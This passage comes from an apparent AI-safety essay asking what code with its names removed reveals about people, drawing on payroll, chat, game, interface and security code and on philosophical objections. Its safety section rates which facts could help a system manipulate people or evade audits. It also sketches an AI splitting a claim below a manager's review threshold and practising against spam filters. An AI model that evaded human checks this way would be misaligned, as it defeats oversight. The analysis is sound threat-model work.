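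Published code often comes with tests like these, so they matter to anyone assembling training data. Lawyers at the French authority write theirs by hand each year, and Merigoux and colleagues were able to use 476 of them. Canonicalizing a program leaves its test data unchanged. A collector could leave the tests out, but someone with a fuzzer may be able to generate new ones from the program alone.

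### Eighty thousand pay rules

In 2016 Canada's federal government replaced a 40-year-old pay system with Phoenix, a commercial product that it adapted for 290,000 employees. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), developers had to program more than 80,000 pay rules into Phoenix, because the staff worked under more than 105 collective agreements as well as other contracts. The department in charge added over 200 custom programs to handle the rules and exchange data with 34 personnel systems.

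The count of 80,000 rules is partly a matter of judgment, and many of them presumably differ only in a rate or a job title. Still, each one specifies what some group of people will be paid under some circumstances.

The Auditor General of Canada estimated that, after Phoenix launched, about 51 per cent of employees had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017. Late or wrong data caused some of these errors and the software's own calculations caused others, so the error rate does not measure how many pay rules the software lacked. But a later review, summarized in the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, found that Phoenix did not match the complexity of the pay rules and agreements.

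The government is preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, another company's product. One lesson of Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules first, and in 2022 officials identified candidates, including pay for staff who temporarily fill a more senior post and a 10-day qualifying condition for some allowances. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found that by September 2025 officials had not agreed on these changes with the unions. The department therefore ordered three custom applications, at about $4 million a year, so that Dayforce could apply the existing rules.

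This is close to a real-world test of what canonicalization can do. The engineers can change the vendor, the program structure and every name in the code, but they cannot drop the 10-day condition, because employees are entitled to what it gives them and their unions have to agree to any change. Meanwhile, the number of agreements has risen to almost 150, according to a Dayforce (2025) news release.

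### Successive versions

Payroll and tax software has to be updated whenever the laws change. If someone had kept the payroll function up to date from 1990 onwards, its constants would have changed as follows. The figures up to 2026 come mainly from the Social Security Administration, and the 2027 cap comes from Kiplinger.

| Version for | Social Security cap | Medicare cap | Extra 0.9 per cent above |
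| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | $51,300 | $51,300 | – |
| 1991 | $53,400 | $125,000 | – |
| 1993 | $57,600 | $135,000 | – |
| 1994 | $60,600 | none | – |
| 2013 | $113,700 | none | $200,000 |
| 2026 | $184,500 | none | $200,000 |
| 2027 | $192,300 | none | $200,000 |

In the rewritten form, the 1991 version adds a second cap, the 1994 version loses a comparison, and the 2013 version gains one. An act of Congress caused each change. After 2013, the first constant rises in most years while the 200,000 stays the same, so a reader can tell the threshold that follows wages from the one that lawmakers fixed.

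Even an unchanged constant can record an event. The Social Security cap stayed at $106,800 from 2009 through 2011 because the formula applies only when pensions receive a cost-of-living increase, and there was none for 2010 or 2011, after the financial crisis. Every other cap since 1982 dates a program to a single year, except $118,500, which applied in both 2015 and 2016.

Nobody could have worked out the 2027 cap from the earlier code, because the formula needed the average wage for 2025, which depended on what millions of people had earned. In July 2026 the Railroad Retirement Board's *Projected Maximum Earnings Bases* (2026), which covers a pension scheme for railway workers with the same cap, projected $190,200. The actual figure was $2,100 higher.

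Changes to hour limits also show up in payroll code. According to amendment notes to the U.S. Code, a special overtime limit for public firefighters and police officers fell from 240 hours to 232 at the start of 1976 and to 216 a year later. Successive versions of a city's payroll program from those years would contain each of the three numbers in turn.

Canonicalization makes changes in the law easier to see in the code. An ordinary comparison of two versions of a program shows new names, tidied loops and moved files alongside the changes made for new law. Perfect canonical forms of the two versions would differ only where the program's behaviour had changed. Some of those differences would be corrected mistakes, but in tax software a large share would come from legislation.

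Old versions of the law can also survive in current software. Merigoux and colleagues found that many of the French authority's tests describe situations that the present tax code would reject, because the lawyers wrote them for earlier editions. *Maintaining Direct File's Fact Graph* (2025) describes a volunteer effort to keep Direct File's published rules accurate, since without such work they remain a record of the law for 2024.

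Payroll systems sometimes have to apply two versions of a rule to the same work. In April 2017 the Canadian government began paying raises under newly signed agreements, backdated by up to four years. It had already paid for that work at the old rates through Phoenix, its payroll software, so the correct back pay depended on the old rate, the new rate and the date the new rate took effect. Phoenix could not process almost 40 per cent of the increases, and staff at the pay centre calculated them by hand.

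## What messaging, game and interface code shows about people

Payroll and tax programs apply rules already written in a law or contract. Programmers of chat services, games and screen buttons rarely have such a text to follow, but they still have to make assumptions about how people get on with each other, what people enjoy and how fast they can move. The code is often the only record of those assumptions.

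### Messaging

Matrix is an open standard for chat that lets people on different servers talk in shared rooms. According to General Intelligence Systems' *Matrix Events Reference*, every message has a common set of fields, including the sender, the room and the time in milliseconds.

A renaming tool can remove less of the English from this software than from the payroll function, because some of the names are part of the program's behaviour. Ruma, an open-source library for the Matrix protocol, has a type called `IgnoredUserListEventContent` for the list of people a user ignores, and a tool could rename it `type1`. But the program also sends the protocol's own name for the list, `m.ignored_user_list`, as text to servers that other people wrote. If the tool changed that name, the servers would no longer recognize the list.

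Suppose everyone who runs Matrix agreed to replace such labels with numbers. The rules about who may do what to whom would remain. Each member of a room has a power level, and Matrix's *m.room.power_levels* sets a default of 50 for anyone who wants to remove or ban a member or delete someone else's message. The authorization rules in the Matrix specification add that you can remove or ban only someone whose level is lower than yours. With `p` for the power levels, the rule for removal is:

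```
if p[a] >= 50 and p[a] > p[b], a may remove b
```

Two moderators at level 50 therefore can't remove each other, and if they have a dispute, they need someone with a higher level to settle it. Matrix's *Room Version 6* also allows only members who could have imposed a ban, and who outrank the banned person, to lift it. An older text of the specification warns that in a room with no power settings, every member is at level 0 and may write the settings, so a server should create them as soon as the room exists. The warning matters only if members might try to take over a room.

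Other rules deal with people who want to avoid someone. Under Matrix's *Ignoring Users*, your program stops receiving an ignored person's messages and should hide the old ones. For XMPP, an older chat standard, the XMPP Standards Foundation's *XEP-0191* requires that users can block a contact, see whom they have blocked, and unblock them, presumably because people reconcile or block someone by mistake. The revision notes in the XMPP Standards Foundation's *Simple Communications Blocking* (2006) list advice on "polite blocking" and a new recommendation that the server answer a blocked person's message with a "service-unavailable" error. Servers use the same error for other problems, so the sender can't be sure that the contact has blocked them. Canonicalizing the code would not remove this tactful, slightly dishonest reply.

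Contact lists describe milder relations. An XMPP contact list records whether each of two people may see when the other is online, so interest can be one-sided. Unanswered requests add more states, and the XMPP Standards Foundation has an appendix on how a server should move between them.

The change list in Matrix's *Client-Server API* includes ignoring users, reporting content and limiting who may alert a whole room at once in a single set of additions. Each deals with a way people annoy one another. Read receipts, which tell a sender that you have seen a message, also caused trouble, and Matrix later added a private kind that keeps your place in the conversation without telling anyone else.

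The rules in this code show that people sometimes want to shut each other out, but not why they quarrel. The messages are inputs, like the electrician's hours, so the code contains no examples of how one person persuades or provokes another.

### Games

A game's rules and difficulty settings are its designer's guesses at what players will find fair and what they will find hard. Chess is a useful example because its rules are so abstract. With the names removed from its code, a chess program still has two sides with matching pieces that take turns on 64 squares. Moving first is a small advantage, which tournaments even out by giving each player both colours about equally often.

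At least one rule of chess concerns human patience. A player may claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Computers have since found endings in which the stronger side can force a win, but only by making far more than 50 such moves, so the limit of 50 does not follow from the geometry of the board. For part of the twentieth century, the International Chess Federation allowed more moves for certain endings, then went back to 50 for all.

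A program that only lists legal moves contains little more than this. A website where people play each other also needs clocks, resignations, draw offers and ratings. In the widely used Elo system, a player rated R_A who meets one rated R_B has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with 1 for a win and a half for a draw. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should average 0.76 a game. A system that learned this formula would have a very small human model, good for predicting who wins at chess.

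*Doom*, a shooting game that id Software released in 1993, contains more opinions about its players. Debian's *p_inter.c* is an archived copy of the source file that handles injuries, deaths and the objects a player picks up. Two of its rules, with the names replaced, come to this:

```
if v1 = 0, v2 = v2 / 2
if v1 = 0 or v1 = 4, v3 = v3 * 2
```

Here `v1` is the difficulty setting, `v2` is the damage a player takes and `v3` is the ammunition in a pickup. Beginners take half damage and get double ammunition. Players on the hardest setting also get double ammunition because, according to a comment that canonicalization would delete, they will need it. Doom Wiki's *Skill level* lists the menu names of the five settings, from "I'm too young to die." to "Nightmare!". The easiest setting is `sk_baby` in the source code, a name that a renaming tool would remove, but the menu names are pictures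 in the game's data files and would survive.

Other rules in the file concern fairness. In most network games, a weapon placed in the level stays there after someone picks it up, so the other players can still take it. Keys stay too. A death with no attacker, such as one in a pool of slime, counts against the player who died.

The programmers also guessed at what players intend. When a player with no ammunition for a better weapon finds some, the game may switch to that weapon. If the player already had some, the game keeps the current weapon because the programmers assumed, as they wrote in a comment, that the "player was lower on purpose", meaning the player had chosen the weaker weapon. The test that applies this guess remains even if the names in the code are changed.

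The programmers wrote a sympathetic message for players who pick up a medical kit when their health is below 25. But the code adds the kit's 25 points before checking their health, and a living player already has at least 1 point, so the total is never below 26 and the message never appears. A thorough canonicalizer would delete the check because it has no effect on the game, even though it shows what the programmers meant to do for a badly hurt player.

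### Hands, eyes and Fitts's law

Interface code contains many constants that depend on the human body. Windows treats two clicks within 500 milliseconds as a double-click by default, and Android allows 300 milliseconds between two taps. Google's Material Design guidelines include animation times from 50 milliseconds to one second. A person who looks away from a button and back may miss an instant change, whereas a program using the interface would need no animation.

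Guidelines also set minimum sizes for anything a user taps. specification.website's *Touch target size* gives the figures from Apple and version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), and Uxcel's *Make sure tap targets are large enough* gives Google's.

| Guideline | Recommended smallest target |
| --- | --- |
| WCAG 2.2, level AA | 24 × 24 CSS pixels |
| WCAG 2.2, level AAA (stricter) | 44 × 44 CSS pixels |
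| Apple | 44 × 44 points |
| Material Design | 48 × 48 density-independent pixels |

These units adjust for the screen's pixel density, so a target stays roughly the same physical size on different devices. In a code sample from Deque's *Touch Target Size*, the Apple rule appears as `width: 44, height: 44`, with no explanation of the number.

The size matters because small targets slow people down and make them miss. The psychologist Paul Fitts measured the effect in 1954. He had 16 people tap a stylus back and forth between two plates as fast as they could, and he varied the plates' width and the distance between them (MacKenzie, 2018, *Fitts' Law*). The average time per movement ranged from 180 milliseconds for the easiest combination to 731 for the hardest.

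In the form that researchers now prefer, Fitts's law is

MT = a + b × log₂(A/W + 1)

MT is the time the movement takes, A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits, and a and b are constants that researchers measure for each device. In MacKenzie (1995), in *Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces*, the mouse has a = 230 milliseconds and b = 166 milliseconds per bit. Suppose the pointer has to travel 14 cm to an icon 2 cm wide:

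MT = 230 + 166 × log₂(14/2 + 1) = 230 + 166 × 3 = 728 milliseconds

If the icon were only 1 cm wide, the same movement would take about 880 milliseconds.

The logarithm probably reflects how people steer their hands. They need a moment to see where the hand is, so they move it in a few bursts, each covering most of the remaining distance. If each burst covers 80 per cent of that distance, a target five times as far away takes one more burst. The number of bursts therefore grows with the logarithm of A/W.

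The form of the law is better established than its constants. MacKenzie's 1995 paper lists six mouse studies whose results imply rates from 2.3 to 12 bits a second, partly because the researchers set up their experiments differently. In the 2018 chapter, 16 regular touchscreen users with an average age of 24 reached 6.85 bits a second on a phone, compared with 3.7 to 4.9 for the mouse in earlier studies. The smallest targets were about 6 mm wide, because pilot tests with smaller ones had produced very high error rates. Designers also have to allow for older users and people with less steady hands. The New Zealand Government's *Touch and pointer target sizing* calls for gaps between targets and testing with thumbs.

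Most programs contain only consequences of Fitts's law, such as the 44 in a button's size. MacKenzie mentions an exception called Jack, a design tool from the University of Pennsylvania that showed simulated people reaching for objects and control panels. Its developers didn't know how fast the figures should move, so they built the law into the program. Canonicalization would keep that formula, which is a small model of how the human arm moves.

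### Time zones

Most phones and computers look up local time in the time zone database, a public collection of rules and data files that volunteers maintain and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes. This year's updates cover changes in two Canadian provinces. According to IANA (2026), British Columbia moved permanently to seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 9 March 2026, the day after what should be its last clock change. Alberta moved permanently to six hours behind on 18 June, and IANA (2026) added that change in the next release.

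Alberta's decision has no practical effect until 1 November, when people there would otherwise have put their clocks back. From then on, a program with the old data will be wrong by an hour. At 18:00 UTC on 1 December, for example, it will show 11 a.m. in Edmonton instead of noon. The sun will be in the same place either way, so the difference comes entirely from a political decision.

A canonicalizer has to keep both old and new time zone entries, since programs still need to convert past dates. It also has to keep place names such as `America/Edmonton`, because other programs use them to look up the entries. Even without the names, the entries would show an offset that changed by an hour every spring and autumn until 2026 and then stayed fixed. Changes are sometimes recorded late. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026a* (2026) corrected the entry for Moldova, which had been changing its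 clocks at the European Union's times since 2022.

### Security code

Much of the code in any public service exists because some people lie and steal. A login page might refuse further attempts after five wrong passwords in 15 minutes, a rule that would be pointless if everyone who tried to log in had the right to. The limit is a compromise between letting owners who have forgotten their password try again and stopping thieves who guess with software.

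Other checks depend on people's habits. A thief with three tries at a four-digit PIN succeeds more often than the 3 times in 10,000 expected if PINs were random, because people choose 1234 or a year of birth. A bank can refuse the most common choices, but its program then contains a list of the PINs people would otherwise pick.

Fraud checks describe how criminals try to escape notice. If someone uses a card in one city and again half an hour later in another 800 km away, the program blocks the card, because the cardholder would have had to travel at 1,600 km an hour. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split a large sum into smaller deposits. The bank's software has to contain the limit, and it usually also looks for groups of deposits just below it. Even with every name removed, the code still describes the reporting rule and how criminals try to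 avoid it.

A simple spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as junk. Suppose a word appears in 2 per cent of junk and 0.01 per cent of wanted mail. Its presence multiplies the odds that a message is junk by 200, and the filter stores a corresponding weight. Canonicalization does not change these weights. They record what swindlers have tried rather than what works, though swindlers presumably repeat the approaches that make money.

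Web browsers also look for deceptive addresses. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, so a criminal can register an address that seems to belong to a bank. To catch this, software uses tables of characters that people are likely to confuse, and these tables directly describe how to fool the human eye.

### Which facts could help a system deceive people

Training data matters for safety if it would help a system manipulate people or get past the people who check its work. The ratings below are rough judgements.

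| Kind of fact | Example in code | Help with manipulation | Help in getting past an audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That users exist | A message has a sender | Almost none | Almost none |
| Their institutions | Alberta's clocks; overtime rules | Little | Little, except for rules about checking |
| Their bodily limits | A 44-point button; Fitts's law | Little | Little |
| Their regular habits | Common PINs | Some | Some |
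| Their susceptibility to deception | Lookalike letters; spam weights | Considerable | Considerable |

Learning that users exist is close to harmless. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that knows what its judges will approve of, and a sender field or a prompt that waits for an answer doesn't reveal that. Most facts about institutions are no more dangerous. A time zone, for example, seems useless for manipulating anyone. The exceptions are rules that describe who checks what, such as the reporting limit for cash or an expenses program that sends only claims above a certain amount to a manager. A system that learned many of these rules might well conclude that people inspect large things and let small ones pass unchecked, which would be useful if it were trying to hide something.

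Information about bodily limits would mainly help a system pass as a person. Some websites check for cursor movements too fast or too straight for a human hand, and a program that obeyed Fitts's law would be harder to catch. That is a risk for websites, but it would not help persuade an engineer that a bad transit design is good. Limits of attention are more relevant to an audit, since a tired or hurried reviewer misses things, but animation times reveal very little about those limits.

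Game settings don't fit any row of the table well, because they describe what people enjoy and what they will put up with. Kumar and Garrabrant had a separate worry about such knowledge, which is that a bug could reverse the sign of a system's objective and make it pursue the opposite of what its designers intended. If that happened, they would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences. *Doom*'s difficulty settings contain too little about preferences to pose much of this danger, but a large collection of games would contain much more.

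The code most useful to a manipulator is code written to stop manipulation. A fraud check lists the kind of mistakes and loopholes that Kumar and Garrabrant feared a system might exploit. The list is narrow, since knowing which letters people confuse reveals little about how to win an argument with them. But a spam filter also judges messages automatically, so anyone who has a copy can keep rewording a message until it passes. A system that trained on the filter's code could practise getting past an audit without interacting with people.

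## The objection that a formal structure does not fix its subject

The rewritten lines from Matrix and *Doom* make sense to anyone who has just read that `p` is a power level and `v1` a difficulty setting. A system trained only on canonicalized code never gets that explanation. It gets only a comparison with 50 and a division by 2, and it may have no way to learn that the first concerns moderators and the second beginners. The system could then learn nothing about people from code that contains a great deal about them.

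### What programmers need besides the code

Software engineers have this problem whenever they take over a program that strangers wrote. *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) defines the problem as discovering the human-oriented concepts behind a program and matching each one to the code that carries it out. Its example is a line of code that requests a seat on a flight, checks that it is available and assigns it to a customer. The phrase "reserves an airline seat" connects to everything else people know about flying, but the code has no such connections.

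They contrast these concepts with ones that belong to programming itself:

| | Programming-oriented concepts | Human-oriented concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Sorting, searching, numerical integration | Reserving a seat, acquiring a target |
| Evidence | Syntax, data flow, control flow | The same, plus names, comments, grouping and conventions |
| Reasoning | Deduction or an algorithm | Plausible guesses from the weight of evidence |
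| Result | Precise and unique | Approximate, with several equivalent versions |

A tool can recognize a sorting routine from its pattern of steps, because sorting is just what those steps do to a list. But Biggerstaff and colleagues see "no a priori connection" between a subject such as airline seat reservations and operations on numbers and data, so no algorithm can match the two with complete confidence.

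Canonicalization removes most of the extra evidence in the right-hand column. According to Biggerstaff and colleagues, people who start on a large unfamiliar program first read the names and comments. One of their examples comes from a debugger, a tool that pauses another program so a programmer can inspect it. Names such as `brkpts` and `breakpoint`, the comments beside them and the blank lines around the group all suggest that these variables record where to pause. Renaming and reformatting remove nearly all of those clues.

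Biggerstaff and colleagues say that the match is often extremely difficult without such clues, but they do not say it is impossible. Whatever names the code uses, the debugger still saves a byte of the other program, overwrites it with an instruction that causes an interruption, and later puts the byte back. Someone who knows how debuggers work could probably recognize this. But that person already has the concept of a debugger and only has to find it in the code, whereas a system that has seen only code would first have to acquire the concept. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, a 1994 restatement, describes the prospects for practical tools more optimistically but repeats that matching structural patterns is not enough.

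### Chess and the Six-Day War

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had already made a more radical argument in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Fodor was attacking AI in general and procedural semantics in particular, roughly the theory that an expression's meaning lies in the procedures a computer carries out with it. Following a suggestion by Georges Rey, Fodor imagined one program that simulates the Six-Day War of 1967 and another that simulates a game of chess. He stipulated that what happens inside the two machines is "identical, step by step" (quoted in Rapaport's *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, 2015). Nothing inside either machine would then determine whether its program was about the war or chess.

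A useful simulation of a war would presumably need fuel, roads and weather, which chess doesn't have, so this pair is hard to take literally. Haugeland (1981) describes a smaller pair in *Semantic engines*. The first game is the solitaire in which you jump one peg over another into an empty hole and remove the jumped peg. The board has 33 holes, and all but the central one start with a peg. The second game has two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a number. All the dominoes except D4 start in the first basket. A move takes three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, and switches each to the other basket. It is legal only if the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the first basket and the other neighbour is in the second.

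The domino game and the peg game are the same game. Each domino stands for a hole, and those in the first basket stand for holes with pegs in them. Switching D2, D3 and D4 is the same as jumping the peg in D2 over D3 into D4. If both programs stored positions in the same way, a perfect canonicalizer would turn them into the same text, and nobody could tell from that text whether the players had pegs or dominoes.

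You can also interpret any program without referring to people. *Implementation is semantic interpretation* (Rapaport, 2005) describes a program with a record containing a student's name, main subject and average grade. You can match the record to a real student, but you can also match the compiled program to bits in a computer. The interpretation in terms of bits is always correct, so a learner could explain everything a payroll program does without assuming that employees exist.

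### Where the purpose is

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who study how engineers should state what software is for, developed a scheme that separates the program from its purpose. The definitions in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* come from their work. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to a project, and the machine is what the engineers will build and connect to it. Three kinds of statement describe the project:

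- R, the requirement, is what people want to be true in the environment.
- W, the domain knowledge, is what is true there regardless of the machine.
- S, the specification, is how the machine must behave at the points where it meets the environment.

The engineers have a correct specification when W and S together entail R.

Zave and Jackson's worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. Suppose R is that entries never outnumber payments. W includes the facts that visitors can get in only by pushing the barrier and that a locked barrier won't move. S tells the machine to unlock the barrier when it has counted more coins than pushes, and otherwise to lock it. The machine detects coins and pushes, but it has no sensor for a person walking into a zoo. With the names removed, the program might be:

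```
n starts at 0
when a happens, add 1 to n
when b happens, subtract 1 from n
send c if n > 0, otherwise send d
```

The same four lines could run a car park that is full when the program starts. Then `a` is a car leaving, `b` is a car entering, `c` raises the barrier and `d` lowers it, so `n` counts free spaces. S has not changed, but combined with different facts about the environment it entails a different requirement, that cars never outnumber spaces.

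The code therefore contains at most S. Zave says that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements, which puts a program's purpose entirely outside its code. Even the connection between the code and the world is informal. In the Waterloo definitions, a designation is an informal description of what a formal term refers to, such as "`a` means that a visitor inserts a valid coin". Programmers keep much of this information in names and comments, which canonicalization deletes.

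Still, S gives some evidence about W and R, because engineers choose S to fit them. Programs also check facts about the environment when their inputs may be wrong. The French tax software rejects a return with both "single" and "married" ticked, and that check puts a fact from W into the code.

### Bender and Koller on learning from form

Fodor, Zave and Jackson were not writing about systems that learn from large collections of code, but Emily Bender and Alexander Koller discuss systems that learn from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between a linguistic form and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data does not include what the form relates to.

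In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can pass for one of them in small talk. Then the other, facing an angry bear with only some sticks for defense, asks for advice. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and has nothing useful to offer.

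Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to code. They consider a language model trained on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, but given no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They argue that this model could not be expected to execute a program and give the correct result. This goes further than Fodor's argument, since the model would lack the program's behaviour as well as its subject.

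Real collections of code rarely meet the thought experiment's condition, because many of the programs come with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Today's language models can often predict what a short program will print, but they were also trained on manuals, tutorials and worked examples, so their success doesn't refute the thought experiment.

### Three claims in the dispute

The claim that code teaches a system about people could mean that the code correlates with facts about people, that the system learns the structure of those facts, or that the system knows those facts are about people.

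The objection does not affect the correlation. In the payroll example, the canonical form carried 2 bits about the employer's overtime threshold. This requires only that different employers' programs behave differently, and it would still be true if every reader thought the program calculated water bills.

Fodor's example even supports the claim about structure. If the war and chess programs run identically, a learner that has mastered one has also mastered the structure of the other. Rapaport tells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists struggling with a molecular structure and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He solved their problem despite mistaking its subject, because they could understand his answer about lattices in terms of chemistry.

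What the objection really threatens is the claim that a learner knows the facts concern people. For the safety of an AI system, though, this may be the least important of the three. Take the expenses program that sends only larger claims to a manager. Without names, and with 1 for approval, it might be:

```
return g(a) if a > 500, otherwise return 1
```

A system that has learned this structure and then gets feedback favouring a result of 1 could split a claim for 900 into two of 450, evading a human check without any idea that `g` is a person. The objection does give some reassurance about the manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant feared, because a system with no idea what a manager is couldn't flatter or mislead one. It gives much less reassurance about a system that learns where people check its work.

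A learner that doesn't recognize its subject could also be harder to supervise. If a model represents a manager only as a function that sometimes returns 0, the transparency tools in STEM AI might find no thoughts about people.

### How many readings fit

Most real programs are much longer than the four-line turnstile program, and a longer program could be much harder to misread. Haugeland agrees that formal symbols by themselves never favour one interpretation over another, but he thinks interpretations that make sense are rare. He imagines a machine that prints strings of digits and signs that look like nonsense, such as `= 5 = 1 ÷`. The machine uses 15 symbols, and there are more than a trillion ways to swap their meanings. One of them turns this string into 1 + 1 = 2 and makes all the other strings true as well.

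The right interpretation also helps you predict what comes next. If the machine has printed `7401`, you can't tell from the symbols alone how the string continues. Under Haugeland's interpretation, the string means "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol must be the one for 3. A learner trained to predict the next symbol would therefore make fewer errors if it found the arithmetic.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar case against the philosopher John Searle. Searle holds that syntax, the formal arrangement of symbols, is not by itself sufficient for semantics, their meaning. In 1990 he wrote that someone could equally choose to read a conversation in Chinese as a game of chess or a set of stock-market predictions. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, replied that this is false for any text of reasonable length. If a reader decides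 that the character for "dog" means IBM, they may manage to turn one sentence into a market forecast. But the character must mean IBM again the next time it appears, and the first sentence has already restricted what the characters around it can mean, so the interpretation soon fails.

Cryptographers can calculate how soon. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so finding the right key takes about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely and independent, but McCarthy puts written English at about 1 bit per letter. Each letter of the coded message therefore supplies about 3.7 bits towards identifying the key:

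88 / 3.7 ≈ 24 letters

McCarthy gives a figure of about 20. Beyond that length, a message is unlikely to have a second solution.

This calculation assumes that the codebreaker already knows English. McCarthy also guessed that a linguist given only a complete Chinese novel could work out most of the words in a year or two, but the linguist would already know about dogs, families and arguments. A system that has seen only code has no such subjects to try. Fewer interpretations fit a longer text, but a reader who has never thought of the right one won't get it from the extra length.

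A logical form of the objection still applies to very large structures. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out, against Bertrand Russell, that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so knowing only the structure tells you almost nothing about the members except how many there are. McCarthy would answer that most such arrangements are extremely complicated. He accepts that you can always invent a language in which the Chinese conversation is a market forecast, but he thinks the rules of that language would be almost as long as the conversation. A learner that prefers short descriptions would reject it. This reply does not rule out the domino game, because its rules are about as short as those of the peg game.

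The length of a program matters in the same way. Take two lines from a payroll program:

```
t = a - 40 if a > 40, otherwise 0
return b * (a - t) + 1.5 * b * t
```

For 46 hours at $80 an hour, the program calculates $3,920 in wages. But it could also calculate a water bill, where the first 40 cubic metres are charged at the basic price and the rest at one and a half times that price to discourage waste. For 46 cubic metres at 80 cents each, the bill is 3,920 cents, or $39.20. Every output is correct under both readings, so Haugeland's test can't be used to choose between them, even though a person receives the wages and pays the bill. Readers would connect the constants 40 and 1.5 with overtime only if they already knew about overtime.

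### Adding a second program

Now suppose that the same collection contains a program that prepares the first one's input:

```
stop with an error if any of a1 to a7 is more than 24
a = a1 + a2 + a3 + a4 + a5 + a6 + a7
```

Seven numbers that can't exceed 24 fit the hours someone works on each day of a week better than they fit daily water use in cubic metres. A household with a burst pipe or a swimming pool to fill could easily use 25 cubic metres in a day, and the water company would want to charge for it. The second program doesn't strictly rule out the water interpretation, because the pipe might carry at most one cubic metre an hour. But this extra assumption makes the interpretation longer and less likely, and weighing interpretations this way is the kind of plausible reasoning that Biggerstaff and colleagues had in mind.

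A reading about equipment hire also passes this test, because a firm that rents out diggers might charge by the hour and add half as much again for use beyond 40 hours a week. To rule that out, the reader needs another program, such as one that deducts 6.2 per cent from the result until the year's total reaches 184,500. If each new program fits one in ten of the remaining wrong subjects, a reader who starts with 1,000 possible subjects will have about one wrong subject left after three programs. Real programs overlap too much for the number to fall that steadily, but a public collection of code contains far more than three programs.

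A learner without outside knowledge has no water reading for the second program to rule out, and it doesn't know that a day has 24 hours. It can find out that the first program's input is a sum of seven numbers between 0 and 24, and that 24 and 7 also appear together in calendar programs, along with 60 and 365. This gives it a more detailed picture of the payroll program, but connects that program only to other code. The case that a learner acquires structure from many programs is therefore strong, but whether it can also identify the subject still depends on what it already knows.

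### What a few labels would add

Even a few labels could change this quickly. Suppose the learner finds out that `a` is the number of hours a person worked in a week. Then `a1` to `a7` must be the hours for each day, `b` is a rate of pay, the result is a wage and the 6.2 per cent comes out of that wage. From one label, the learner can interpret at least ten other quantities, because the programs already show how they are related.

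Researchers in machine translation have done something like this with whole languages. In 2017 Mikel Artetxe, Gorka Labaka and Eneko Agirre started with a separate map of the words in each of two languages. Each map placed words close together if people use them in similar contexts. The researchers matched the maps using as few as 25 pairs of translated words, or even just the numerals both languages share, and got results comparable to those from much larger dictionaries. The languages had similar structures because people use both to talk about much the same world. A map of software may match a map of human life much less closely, so matching them would probably take more labels.

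Bender and Koller could reply that a label is only more form. If the learner has no idea what a person is, the phrase "hours a person worked" is just another string of symbols. This is a good reply to the claim that a label gives the learner understanding, but it matters less to the question of what the system can do.

Suppose an employer wants to reduce its wage bill, but tells the system only which output to reduce and that it may divide `a` between several runs of the program. The system could replace one run of 46 hours with one of 40 and one of 6. At $80 an hour, the total would fall from $3,920 to $3,680. Congress hoped employers would spread work among more people, and the system would have recommended doing so without any concept of an employee.

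Labels are also hard to keep out. Canonicalized code still contains on-screen text such as the library's overdue notice. Even if a developer removed all of this text, once the system was in use, people would make requests in their own words and accept or reject its answers. Each exchange could link part of what the system has learned from code to something people care about.

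## How much purpose language models recover when names are removed

Several research groups have removed the names from programs and asked language models to describe what was left. The models had all been trained on enormous amounts of human text, so the results show how well a system with that background can describe the code, but not what a system could learn from code alone.

### Renaming source code

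Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used Python programs from two collections. ClassEval contains classes, which are bundles of data and related functions, for jobs such as running a game or storing recently used data. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to contest problems. The researchers left each program's structure and behaviour alone and changed its names in four ways:

- placeholders such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`, much like those in canonicalized code
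- strings of characters that look almost alike
- words from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

Four language models summarized the programs. GPT-4o then compared each summary with a reference and rated it from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a 100-point scale. The scores after renaming combine all four methods.

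| Programs summarized | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single functions | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

For whole classes, scores fell by 11 to 29 points when names were removed. GPT-4o's score of 58.7 is close to "fair" on the rating scale, meaning a summary captures some of the intent but misses important elements. On LiveCodeBench, scores fell by just over 3 points on average.

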